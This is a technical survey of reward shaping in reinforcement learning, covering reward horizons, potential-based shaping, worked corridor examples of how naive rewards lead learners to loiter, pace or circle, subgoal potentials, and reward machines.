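These results support a link between shorter horizons and faster learning, but they don't show the exponential growth in Horizon-Learn's worst case. Finishing time grew a little more than fourfold between horizons of 12 and 34, whereas 22 extra steps with four actions available at each would multiply the number of plans by about eighteen trillion.

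Laud's experiment varied the accuracy of the potentials along with the delay, so either could explain the slower learning. With a horizon of one, every potential was exact, and wider bands made the potentials cruder. Their accuracy matters because, by Wiewiora's equivalence, a Q-learner shaped with these potentials behaves like an unshaped one that uses them as its starting estimates.

A horizon of one is also not enough to make learning fast. Müller and Kudenko's Q-learner had exact potentials but still learned badly from the wrong starting estimates. They point out that earlier theory about effective potentials did not account for the link between rewards and starting estimates.

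### Letting the learner look less far

Later writers still treat the speed of learning as a separate problem from keeping the best policies unchanged. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily even though the best policies stay the same. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) found little theory that explicitly states the gains in learning speed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the reward horizon as one of several partial accounts of those gains.

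One gap in Laud's account is what the learner does with a short horizon. Horizon-Learn receives *H* and looks no further ahead, but an ordinary algorithm receives only the shaped rewards and still computes long-term consequences with the original discount factor. For this reason, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) argue in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that potential-based shaping need not speed up learning even when the potential is the true value.

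Their method also reduces how far ahead the learner looks. The designer supplies a guess *h*(*s*) at each state's value and a number λ between 0 and 1. The learner trains with the reward *R* + (1 − λ)γ*h*(*s′*) and the smaller discount factor λγ. Setting λ = 1 gives the original task, while at λ = 0 the learner considers only the next step and relies on *h* for everything after it.

With the poor guess *h*(B) = 2 and λ = 0, the toll again scores 0.8 against 1 for the coin, so the learner wrongly takes the coin however long it trains. With *h*(C) = 9 and λ = 0.5, the toll scores about 3.7, and the learner chooses it. Potential-based shaping cannot cause a permanent error like the first, because it does not change which policy is best.

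Cheng and colleagues prove that a policy's shortfall in the native task is the sum of a regret, which comes from solving the easier task imperfectly, and a bias, which comes from solving the easier task instead of the native one. A small λ makes the regret easier to reduce, and the bias is zero if *h* is the true value. Designers seldom have the true value, so the method raises λ toward 1 during training.

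The new method was tested on simulated robots with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous movements, and each test was repeated 30 times. On a reaching task that gave −1 at every step until the arm reached its target, soft actor-critic learned poorly with or without potential-based shaping. It learned much faster with the new method, which used a guess based on distance. Overall, potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping.

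That last result is weaker evidence against potential-based shaping than it looks. Cheng and colleagues tuned the learning rates and discount factor for the unshaped algorithm, and gave their own method extra tuning for λ. They also suggest that potential-based shaping did worse partly because it changed the scale of the rewards. Their test on a hopping robot is better evidence for a shorter horizon, because performance fell when they held λ above 0.98, which is close to the full original task.

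### Ruling out parts of the task

Looking fewer steps ahead reduces the work per decision, and a designer's knowledge can also reduce the number of states worth visiting. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues analysed this second effect in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) for a learner that explores by giving bonuses to rarely tried actions. The designer supplies a rough value for each state and a factor β, such that the true value is at most β times the rough one.

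For example, if a state's rough value is 4 and β is 1.5, the state cannot be worth more than 6. If the learner can get 7 another way, it soon stops visiting that state and any others it can reach only through it. In a maze with the start in the middle, the learner can stop exploring the half without the goal. The main term of the bound on lost reward then depends on the states that remain, much as Laud's bound depends on the critical region.

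In simulations by Gupta and colleagues, the shaped learner did better than the unshaped one, and the gain was larger in a corridor with a useless branch than in one with only one way to go. They made their rough value estimates by randomly rescaling the true values, so the simulations show how decent estimates can help but not how to find them. They also used the estimates to cap the learner's values and scale its bonuses, not as an added reward, so the theorem does not cover simply training on *R + F*.

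When the shaping reward depends on the learner's successes, the learner needs another way to explore until it first succeeds. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a task whose size depends on two numbers, *n*₁ and *n*₂. Without help, the expected cost is at least 2 to the power *n*₁, minus 1. An exploration bonus reduces it to *n*₁(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 2), and adding a learned shaping reward reduces it to at most *n*₁ + *n*₂ + 2. If both numbers are 20, these values are over a million, 840 and 42. After the first success, the learned reward makes the best action recognisable one step ahead, which is Laud's horizon of one.

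### Delays that do little harm

A long reward horizon does not always make a task hard. Suppose a game consists of ten choices between a right and a wrong option. In one version, the player receives a prize at the end only if all ten choices were right. In the other, the player receives one point for each right choice, all at the end. Both versions have a reward horizon of ten, because no reward arrives before the tenth choice.

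If a learner plays at random after its first choice, a right first choice leads to the prize in the first game once in 512 plays. In the second game, a right first choice leads to 5.5 points on average and a wrong one to 4.5, and a few dozen plays are enough to see the difference.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) turns this into a measure of difficulty. It considers a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of *k* actions, follows each with random play to the end of the episode, repeats this *m* times per sequence, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. With *A* actions and *T* steps per episode, the algorithm needs *T*²*A*^*k* × *m* steps in total. The effective horizon is the smallest value of *k* + log_*A*(*m*) for which the algorithm works, so it counts both how far the algorithm looks ahead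 and how much random play it needs to judge what comes afterwards.

They compared the effective horizon with an older measure close to Laud's, the effective planning window, which counts only how many steps of reward the learner must consider. Their 155 test tasks came from video games and grid worlds without chance events. The effective horizon had a correlation of 0.81 with the training time of PPO, a common deep learning algorithm, compared with 0.69 for the planning window. For DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.58.

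The comparison changes when it comes to shaping. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of 33 grid worlds and checked how well each measure predicted the change in training time:

| Prediction | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning window | 0.20 | 0.70 | factor of 2.1 | factor of 12 |
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 0.35 | factor of 2.4 | factor of 12 |
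| No change | 0 | 0 | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.9 |

They conclude that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping. For DQN, however, the planning window ranked the effects better, which fits Laud's results with ordinary Q-learning. The bottom row also shows that shaping typically changed training time by a factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, while both measures usually predicted a much larger change or one in the wrong direction.

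## Six ways to put "stay close to the goal" into numbers

A designer can turn "stay close to the goal" into a number in many ways, and in a small task we can work out exactly what each one rewards. Take a corridor where a robot starts three steps from the goal. On each turn it can go forward, go back or wait. Reaching the goal gives a native reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step gives 0, and γ = 0.9. The best policy is to walk straight to the goal, which returns 0.81.

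In the table, *d* is the number of steps left to the goal after the robot's move. Each return covers the whole episode and includes the native reward.

| Translation | Reading of the phrase | Return for reaching the goal | Return for another course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A bonus of 1/(1 + *d*) on every step | be near | 2.40 | 4.83 for stopping one step short |
| 2. A penalty of −*d* on every step | don't be far away | −2.09 | 0 for falling into a pit |
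| 3. +1 for each step nearer | get nearer | 3.52 | 5.26 for pacing back and forth |
| 4. +1 for each step nearer, −1 for each step away | get nearer on balance | 3.52 | 0.53 for pacing back and forth |
| 5. Shaping from the potential Φ = −*d* | arrive | 3.81 | 3 for never arriving |
| 6. The same potential, with a wall in the way | arrive | 3.43 | 3 for never arriving |

### Rewards for being in a place

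The closeness bonus is the most literal translation. It gives 1/2 per turn one step from the goal, so a robot that waits there forever collects 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Stepping into the goal gives a bonus of 1 plus the native reward of 1, but then the rewards stop. The best policy is therefore to walk two steps and stay there. Even a robot that never leaves the start collects 2.5, slightly more than one that walks to the goal.

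This reward would suit a robot whose whole job is to stay close to a person as they move around. Here the task is to arrive, and an agent that arrives gives up the bonuses it could have kept collecting nearby. The native reward would have to be above 4 for finishing to be the better choice, and above 49 if γ were 0.99, because a higher γ gives future bonuses more weight.

The distance penalty uses the same measurement but penalizes the robot for being far away. Walking to the goal gives −2 on the first step, −1 on the second and the native reward on the third, so the return is −2 − 0.9 + 0.81 = −2.09. Waiting at the start forever returns −30. In a corridor where the goal is the only way out, the robot learns from this penalty to walk straight there.

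Suppose there is also a pit beside the start, on the side away from the goal. Falling in ends the episode with a total reward of 0, which beats −2.09, so the best policy is to jump. The designer could penalise the robot for falling in by the pit's distance from the goal. This pit is four steps from the goal, so jumping would return −4 and walking would be better again. But if the robot started five steps from the goal, walking would return −8.39 and jumping −6, so jumping would still be better.

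Both failures occur because a reward with the same sign on every step favours long episodes if it is positive and short ones if it is negative, however the episode ends. Adding 3 to every reward in the penalty version would leave the ranking of places unchanged, but the robot would loiter instead of jumping into the pit. Waiting one step from the goal would then return 20, compared with 4 for entering the goal.

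Müller and Kudenko explain that adding a constant *c* to every reward has the same effect as giving every state a potential of *c*/(γ − 1), or −30 when *c* is 3. This is harmless in a task that never ends, but if the task ends, the final state must have a potential of 0. A proper potential would therefore add 30 to the step into the goal, while the plain constant adds only 3.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

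The one-way progress bonus removes the incentive to loiter, since a robot that stands still gets no reward, but it rewards pacing more than reaching the goal. Walking to the goal returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52. Stepping forward and back forever gives a reward of 1 on every second turn, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. Walking to the last square before the goal and pacing there returns slightly more, 5.74.

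The best-known case of this flaw is in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Their learner had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and, once it could do that, ride to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that also passes credit back to choices made some steps earlier.

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish magazine article about teaching a computer to ride a bicycle, describes the balancing stage. The learner received the angle, speed and acceleration of the bicycle's lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. At every time step it chose how hard to twist the handlebars and could also shift its weight to one side. The only feedback was a punishment for falling over. The longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. Training stopped once the bicycle could stay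 up for 1,000 seconds, which took about 500 falls on average across 40 learners.

A punishment for falling was enough at this stage because a beginner falls often, and soon after the mistake that caused the fall. But a beginner covers 7 metres at best, so it will not earn a reward by accidentally reaching a goal 1,000 metres from the start. Randløv and Alstrøm also point out that the learner had to solve two problems at once, balancing and steering.

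Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the learner for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, which produced the circles described earlier. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 20 to 50 metres takes a bicycle 40 to 100 metres nearer to a distant goal and the same distance back, so the learner collected a reward on every lap without being punished for the return. They noted in the passage Klassen quotes that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

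Randløv writes that one attraction of reinforcement learning is that the trainer doesn't need to know the right action, only which states of the system are good and which to avoid. This helps to explain the slip. "Fallen over" is a state, and punishing it worked. "Driving toward the goal" describes a change between two states, and a designer who assigns a value to a change also has to assign one to the reverse change.

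### Charging for the way back

The two-way version does this by subtracting 1 for every step away from the goal. Pacing now returns 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or 0.53. Walking to the goal still returns 3.52 and stopping one step short returns 1.9, so the best policy in this corridor is to walk to the goal, as intended.

Pacing still yields a small net reward, because the reward for stepping forward always comes one turn before the penalty for stepping back, and γ shrinks the penalty. Without discounting, the two would cancel.

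With γ = 1, the potential −*d* gives shaping rewards of exactly +1 and −1. With γ = 0.9, the designer gets these values by leaving the discount factor out of the formula, which Parr says people sometimes do in practice. The theorem guaranteeing that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged doesn't cover this shortcut.

The shortcut can fail when there is a wall. Suppose a wall closes the corridor just before the goal, and the only way round starts behind the robot, taking three steps away from the goal and then six toward it. The designer measures straight-line distance in steps, ignoring the wall. The native task still favours going round, which returns 0.43, over staying, which returns 0. With the two-way reward, going round returns 1.14, but walking two steps to the wall and waiting there forever returns 1.9, so waiting becomes the best policy.

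### Distance as a potential

The designer restores the guarantee in the open corridor by using the potential Φ = −*d* and keeping γ in the formula. The three steps to the goal then earn shaping rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1. Their discounted sum is 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3, and adding the native reward gives 3.81.

Every other course that goes on forever also earns 3 from shaping:

- A robot that waits at the start earns 0.3 per turn, and 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.
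- A robot that paces earns 1.2 going forward and −0.7 going back. Each round trip is worth 0.57, and the whole series adds up to 3.
- A robot that walks to the last square and waits there earns 1.2, then 1.1, then 0.1 per turn, which again makes 3.

The total is always 3 because the shaping adds the starting potential, here −3, with its sign reversed, as in the short proof by Jenner and colleagues. The courses differ only in the native reward, which goes to the robot that arrives. The designer no longer has to decide whether "stay close" means being near or getting nearer.

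The robot earns 0.3 for waiting, even though it gets no closer to the goal, because the potential is negative and the next state's potential is discounted. At distance 3, the potential is −3. If the robot waits, its potential is still −3 one turn later, but discounting by γ = 0.9 changes that to −2.7. The shaping reward is the discounted new potential minus the old one, which is −2.7 − (−3) = 0.3. In general, waiting at distance *d* earns (1 − γ)*d*.

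Even a step backwards earns a positive reward if the robot is far enough from the goal. Moving from *d* to *d* + 1 gives 0.1*d* − 0.9, which is positive when the robot is more than nine steps away. If γ is 0.99, the threshold rises to 99 steps. Müller and Kudenko derive the general condition for this kind of error. By the arithmetic above, negative potentials cause it far from the goal, where the potential is most negative, although they write that it is more likely close to the goal.

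None of this adds to the total over a whole episode, but a learner that starts with estimates of zero and happens to try waiting first will keep waiting until it randomly chooses another action.

The pit is also more tempting on a first try than it should be. It ends the episode, so its potential has to be 0, and jumping in from the start earns a shaping reward of 3 in one step, while a step toward the goal earns only 1.2. Over a whole episode, though, every course earns the same 3 in shaping reward, and reaching the goal earns 3.81 in total.

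Ng, Harada and Russell tested a distance potential on the grid described earlier, where moves succeed 80 per cent of the time. The start and goal were in opposite corners, and there was no discounting. They estimated the true value of each state as −d/0.8, where d is the distance to the goal, and used that estimate as the potential. They also tried half that potential and compared both with no shaping, as Klassen's slides describe.

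In the open part of the grid, the full potential adds +1 on average to an attempt to move toward the goal. This cancels the step's native reward of −1, so the attempt earns 0 on average, while an attempt to move away earns −2. With half the potential, the averages are −0.5 and −1.5. The good move still earns one point more, even though the designer's estimate is wrong by a factor of two. Without shaping, both moves earn −1, so the reward from one step doesn't distinguish them. Klassen concludes that the idea of potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice.

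A distance potential worked well on that grid for two reasons. Waiting earned no shaping reward because γ was 1, and since there were no obstacles, the distance to the goal was close to the distance the learner had to travel.

### A potential that ignores the wall

Straight-line distance is a poor guide in the corridor with the wall. The robot starts at a distance of 3 from the goal and the dead end is at 1, but the route round the wall first takes the robot out to 6. With the potential −*d*, going round the wall returns 3 + 0.43 = 3.43, and every path that never reaches the goal returns 3. This potential therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas the two-way reward changed it on the same map.

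The first steps give the learner the opposite impression:

| Route | Shaping reward on each step |
|---|---|
| Into the dead end | 1.2, 1.1, then 0.1 for each turn spent waiting |
| Round the wall | −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, then 1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 |

A learner that starts with estimates of zero will soon favour the dead end. Once there, it earns 0.1 each time it waits or bumps into the wall, and its estimate for those actions climbs toward 1. To find the goal, it has to leave by random choices, return to the start, and then take three steps in a row that each earn a negative reward. An unshaped learner would prefer no direction until it first reached the goal, so it would probably get out sooner.

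With unlimited training, the shaped learner would still find its way round the wall. But if the designer stops training after a fixed number of steps, the robot may end up standing at the wall, as it would have with the two-way reward.

Measuring distance in steps along the open route removes most of the problem. The start is then nine steps from the goal and the dead end is eleven, so the first step toward the dead end earns 0 and the first step round the wall earns 1.8. The designer needs a map for this and may not have one. The robot also still earns 0.9 for waiting at the start.

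### Adding a constant to the potential

To remove the reward for waiting, the designer might raise the potentials so that none is negative. Adding 3 to the potential of every state except the goal gives Φ = 3 − *d*, which is 0 at the start and 2 on the last square before the goal. The best policy stays the same, but the rewards for single steps change a lot, as the middle column shows. The last column uses the closeness bonus from the beginning of the section, 1/(1 + *d*), as a potential, with the goal set to 0.

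| Step, native reward included | Φ = −*d* | Φ = 3 − *d* | Φ = 1/(1 + *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from the start | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Forward to the last square | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Back to the start | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.11 |
| Wait on the last square | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| Into the goal | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Raising the potentials by 3 makes waiting on the last square unattractive, but it also makes the total reward for stepping into the goal −1. On that step, the robot loses its accumulated potential of 2 and receives a native reward of only 1. A learner whose estimates start at zero will avoid the goal after its first visit, until its estimates for all other actions on that square have fallen below −1.

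Müller and Kudenko work out how large a potential can be before this happens. If the learner's estimates start at zero and the task gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, every potential must be between 0 and 1. If potentials are below 0, ending the episode anywhere gives a positive reward, as it did at the pit. If they are above 1, even reaching the goal gives a negative reward. They add that this kind of shaping cannot create the incentive to finish at the goal, which has to come from the native reward.

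The potential 1/(1 + *d*) stays within those limits, and every entry in its column has the right sign. When the robot received the same number as a bonus on each step, it learned to stop one square short of the goal. The designer's measure of closeness was good enough, and the mistake was giving the robot its full value on every step.

This potential also has a limit: at nine or more steps from the goal, it rises too slowly to make up for the discount, so a step forward doesn't earn a positive reward. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by making the potential grow exponentially. If it grows by a fixed factor with each step toward the goal, a step forward earns a positive reward at any distance, as long as that factor is greater than 1/γ (about 1.11 in this corridor). On the final step, the native reward still has to be large enough to offset the potential.

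Their rule for the constant also accounts for the native reward and the starting estimates. If each step has a native reward of *r* and the estimates start at *Q*₀, the rule adds *r*/(1 − γ) − *Q*₀ to every potential except those of final states. The first term is the discounted total the robot would collect by receiving *r* forever. The second cancels the starting estimates, which act like an extra potential, as Wiewiora's equivalence implies.

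They tested the rule with Q-learning on a grid, using distance to the goal as the potential, γ = 0.95, and initial Q-values of −1, 0 or 1. When the native reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 training steps only with the constant that matched the initial Q-values. With the other constants, performance did not improve in that time, even though the potential ranked every square correctly.

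When every step instead had a native reward of −1, the rule lowered all the potentials by about 20. That added about 20 to the reward for ending an episode, including the episodes that Müller and Kudenko cut off after 250 steps. In some runs with the right constant, the agent learned very quickly. In others, it kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had been cut off and did not find the best route before training ended. Each setting had only five runs, too few to estimate how often this would happen.

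Müller and Kudenko then used DQN, the version of Q-learning with a neural network, on two standard control tasks with γ = 0.99 and ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright and gets +1 for every step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. Parr uses the same task to illustrate how shaping helps. If only crashing is penalized, all other positions look alike until the penalty has spread back through the estimates, and a potential based on the pole's angle shows much sooner that tipping is bad. Müller and Kudenko used such a potential, which covers only half of the description because it ignores the ends of the track. It still led to faster learning and a better policy than no shaping when the constant they added to each step's reward was zero or negative.

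With a positive constant, performance stayed close to zero. A constant of 1 per step, for example, lowers every potential by 100. Dropping the pole therefore brings an immediate gain of 100 on top of the usual reward, while keeping it up brings 1 or 2 per step.

In Mountain Car, the other task, the learner must drive an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking back and forth, with a native reward of −1 per step. The potential was the car's speed, which is only a rough translation of "build up momentum" because the car has to slow down each time it turns round. The rule gives a constant of about +1 per step here, and this produced the best policies. Runs solved the task reliably only with constants of 0 and 1. The constant of 1 also added 100 to the reward for ending an episode, but the runs did not get stuck on early cut-offs as some had on the grid.

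## Rewarding subgoals when most states cannot be valued

A designer can use distance to assign a number to every square of a corridor, but many descriptions identify only a few states. Given "get the key, then open the door", the designer can tell whether the robot has the key, but has no basis for preferring one square of empty floor to another.

Laud calls the states that a designer singles out subgoals. The designer must place them, by deciding which states count as subgoals, and value them, by choosing a potential for each subgoal and a lower one for every other state. The shaping reward is the usual difference in potential, so neither choice can change which policies are best, provided the potential is zero where episodes end. Both choices affect how long a learner takes to find those policies.

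### Exact values and rough ones

The first of Laud's two versions sets each subgoal's potential to its true value, and every other state's potential to the lowest true value in the task. If every state is a subgoal, this is the same as opportunity value. With fewer subgoals, the designer has to know fewer values, but those values still have to be exact.

The second version drops that requirement. It gives subgoals a potential above their true value and other states a potential below theirs. This works perfectly only if a robot that follows the best policy for *n* steps always ends on a subgoal, and one that follows any other policy never does. Laud asks designers to meet these conditions as closely as their knowledge allows.

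Subgoal placement matters more when the values are rough, because a subgoal on a poor route then makes that route look better than it is. Exact values prevent this, although the poor route can still look better than a good one whose squares have the low default value.

### Stopping just short of a subgoal

Suppose two routes lead from a junction to a goal with a reward of 10, one taking five steps and the other seven, with γ = 0.9. The designer marks one subgoal four steps along the short route and one three steps along the long route, and gives them their exact values, 10 and 7.29. Every other square before the goal gets 5.90, the lowest true value on the map.

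After three steps along the short route, the robot is one square short of the subgoal. That position has a true value of 9 but a potential of 5.90. After three steps along the long route, the robot is on a subgoal. The table omits the junction's own potential, which would lower every score by the same amount.

| Route | True return | Score after three steps | Score after four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
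| Short | 6.56 | 0.729 × 5.90 = 4.30 | 0.656 × 10 = 6.56 |
| Long | 5.31 | 0.729 × 7.29 = 5.31 | 0.656 × 5.90 = 3.87 |

A learner that looks three steps ahead takes the long route, and one that looks four steps ahead takes the short one.

Laud calls the undervaluation the shaping error. For a look of *n* steps from state *s*, it is

γⁿ × the expected value of [*V*(*s*ₙ) − *V*_min], counting only the cases where *s*ₙ is not a subgoal.

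Here *s*ₙ is the state that the best policy reaches after *n* steps, and *V*_min is the default potential. At the junction, the error is 0.729 × (9 − 5.90), or about 2.3, for three steps and zero for four.

Laud proved that the shaping induces a reward horizon of *H* if, in every relevant state, the error is at most ε for some lookahead of up to *H* steps. The proof relies on exact subgoals never overvaluing a state, so a bad action cannot score above its true value, and the best action can score at most ε below its true value. Any action that scores within ε of the top score therefore has a true value within 2ε of the best.

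The factor γⁿ also shrinks the error as the lookahead gets longer. If the learner looks far enough ahead, discounting makes everything beyond that point negligible, and it needs no subgoals. Subgoals are useful because they allow a much shorter lookahead.

### Spacing subgoals on a grid

A designer can place subgoals so that a robot on the best route lands on one after exactly *n* steps, but can guarantee this only if the task has no randomness. Laud tested exact subgoals on his 100 by 100 grid. He marked diagonal lines of cells 1, 4, 7 or 10 moves apart and gave the cells on them their true values. The other cells got −35, close to the true value of the starting corner.

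On this grid, a move toward the goal makes progress about 90 per cent of the time, counting the random moves that happen to help. One slip is usually enough to leave the robot between two diagonals at the end of its look. Consider a robot on a diagonal about fifty moves from the goal and away from the walls, where a cell is worth roughly 300. Laud's formula gives these errors when it looks ahead by one spacing:

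| Spacing | Chance of ending between diagonals | Shaping error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 30% | about 100 |
| 7 | 52% | about 175 |
| 10 | 65% | about 220 |

Closer diagonals give earlier feedback and less error, but the designer must know the exact values of more cells. Even a spacing of 10 requires the values of 1,000 of the 10,000 cells.

Laud found that Q-learning was faster with all four spacings than without shaping, but that it slowed down as the spacing grew. Errors as large as those in the table would badly mislead a learner that relied only on its next few steps. Q-learning also passes back values from later steps, so the errors slow its training instead of leaving it with a bad policy. Laud thinks the errors may account for most of the learning time at the wider spacings. His experiment cannot separate their effect from that of delayed feedback, because the errors and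 the delay both grow with the spacing.

His next experiment used rough values. He estimated that the highest value on the grid was about 700, multiplied it by ten to make the subgoals attractive, and divided by the roughly 200 steps to the goal, which gave 35 points per step. He then placed subgoals along the left and top walls, because a robot that slips toward a wall stays where it is. The subgoals were again 1, 4, 7 or 10 steps apart, and each got 35 times its distance from the start. All other cells got 0.

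These subgoals don't meet most of the conditions for rough values. Many routes through the middle of the grid are about as good as the one along the walls but pass through none of the subgoals. The potentials are also far too high. A subgoal 100 steps along has a potential of 3,500, so the robot earns 3,465 for stepping onto it and loses 3,500 for stepping off onto an unmarked cell.

Even so, the learners became faster as the spacing shrank, and they reached the best performance at about the same times as the learners with exact subgoals, which surprised Laud. At a spacing of 10, about twenty values from a one-line calculation worked roughly as well as a thousand exact ones. This suggests that a designer with limited knowledge should use it to find a good route before trying to refine the values.

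With a spacing of 4, performance got slightly worse for a while during training. Laud suggests that the subgoals on the left wall may have drawn the robot left when it should have gone up or right. He did not test this explanation, and it does not explain why the other spacings showed no dip.

### Credit that lasts after the robot moves on

On Laud's grid, a robot loses a subgoal's potential as soon as it steps onto an unmarked cell. This is awkward for a task like "get the key, then open the door". If the key's square is a subgoal, the robot earns a reward for reaching it and loses that reward on its way to the door, but the designer wants the credit to last as long as the robot has the key.

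The state therefore has to record which stages the robot has completed. Ng, Harada and Russell did this in a grid where the robot had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. Klassen explains that they enlarged the state to include the flags collected so far, and used the potential

Φ(*s*) = −*t* × (5 − *n* − 0.5)/5,

where *n* is the number of flags collected and *t* is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. The formula divides the task into five equal stages. The 0.5 places the robot halfway through its current stage, since the potential ignores its position.

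If *t* is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises to −35, −25, −15 and −5 as the robot collects the flags. Without discounting, each flag collected in the right order earns a shaping reward of 10, and the steps in between earn none. The robot can't earn the 10 again by returning to a flag's square, because *n* does not change. The designer only has to estimate *t*, and even a poor estimate keeps the stages in the right order. Ng and colleagues compared this potential with a more finely tuned one and with no shaping, and report that potentials of this kind can reduce learning time.

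### Descriptions that no reward over states can express

Sometimes the task cannot be stated without recording which stages are complete. Suppose the state contains only the robot's position, and the robot stands between the key and the door. It should go to the key if it doesn't have it and to the door if it does, but a policy that depends only on position has to choose the same action in both cases.

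Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined how far this problem extends. They considered rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, and three ways in which a designer might describe a task:

- a set of acceptable policies
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some of them uncompared
- a ranking of possible histories, such as preferring to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, but also accepting a subgoal within twenty

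For each kind of description, they proved that there are tasks and environments for which no such reward works.

Suppose, for example, that a robot on a grid should "always move the same direction", and the state is its position. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No reward can make only these four policies best, because left and up would then both be best actions in every cell, and a robot that went left in some cells and up in others would do equally well while breaking the rule. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be exactly the best set for some reward only if the designer can list the allowed actions for each state so that the set contains every policy that keeps to the lists.

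This failure is common in small random tasks. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, most of which had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. A suitable reward existed less often when the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

The same work includes an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it compares each one with the policies that differ from it by a single action and solves a system of linear inequalities. But the designer has to know the environment, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

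Abel and colleagues set aside how rewards affect learning speed, so the limits they identify apply to the native reward. Potential-based shaping cannot remove these limits, because it leaves the set of best policies unchanged. A designer whose description fails the test has to change the state first. On the grid, adding the robot's first direction to the state is enough, since each later state then has exactly one allowed action.

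### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a systematic way to add such memory. A reward machine runs alongside the task and has a small, finite set of machine states that represent stages, rules for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward for each situation. The designer also supplies a labelling function, which detects the events from the robot's steps.

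The key-and-door task needs three machine states:

1. In "no key", picking up the key leads to "has key" and gives a reward of 0. Trying the door changes nothing.
2. In "has key", opening the door leads to "finished" and gives a reward of 1.
3. "Finished" ends the episode.

The reward for trying the door depends on what happened earlier, so it is a function of both position and machine state. A standard algorithm can learn from the pair. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes the machine state as encoding how far the agent has advanced toward the goal. The flag count in Ng and colleagues' grid does the same.

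Machines can also include loops, alternatives and prohibitions. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' examples, a robot has to bring coffee to an office, and breaking a decoration on the way ends the episode without a reward. A machine has a finite number of states, so it cannot keep an unlimited count of something like how often the robot has visited a room.

The designer can also calculate potentials from the machine without choosing any numbers. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small task in which the learner can trigger any event in one step, and compute the value of each machine state in that task. With γ = 0.9, "has key" is worth 1, "no key" is worth 0.9 and "finished" is worth 0.

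They then use the *negative* of these values as the potential, which they say encourages the agent to move toward completing the task. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the positive sign also worked in practice and gave shaping rewards that were easier to interpret. The key-and-door machine shows why:

| Step, native reward included | Positive sign | Negative sign |
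|---|---|---|
| Wander without the key | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Pick up the key | 0 | 0 |
| Wander with the key | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Open the door | 0 | 2 |

Picking up the key and opening the door both earn more than wandering when the sign is positive. When it is negative, opening the door stands out, but picking up the key earns less than doing nothing. The positive sign therefore gives a clearer first signal to a learner whose estimates start at zero.

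Neither version helps the robot find the key, since all positions within a stage have the same potential. Toro Icarte and colleagues shorten the search in another way, by replaying every step as if the machine had been in each of its other states. A robot that reaches the door without the key can then learn the route for when it has the key.

They also trained a separate policy for each stage, with a bonus for completing it, and found that this can give a worse overall result. The policy for fetching coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another is better placed for the trip to the office. Similarly, if one key is 2 steps from the robot and 10 from the door, and another is 4 steps from each, a policy trained only to fetch a key picks the first, and the robot needs 12 steps instead of 8. A potential over stages avoids this permanent error because the learner still optimises the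 whole task.

### Shaping from an expert's sketch

A designer who can sketch the layout as well as the stages can also give the robot feedback within a stage. Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, ask an expert for a simplified model of the task and a rule that maps each real situation to a state in the model. A planner finds the lowest-cost path to the goal in the model, and the potential is minus that cost. In the key-and-door task, the path leads to the key first, so approaching the key raises the potential, and picking it up makes the door the next destination.

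The learner also receives the next step of the plan as an input, which identifies its current subgoal. Jewett and Saisubramanian tested this on simulated tasks that took hundreds of steps and gave a reward only for success. In the key-and-door task, the key and door changed position between episodes. The researchers compared two kinds of sketch. One divided the floor into a grid of cells, and the other recorded only the robot's room and the objects near it.

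On average over five training runs, the method learned the key-and-door task efficiently with either sketch. The room sketch failed in a U-shaped maze and in a field of lava because each is a single room, so the sketch gave almost no feedback along the way. A coarse description was good enough only where its stages were close together.

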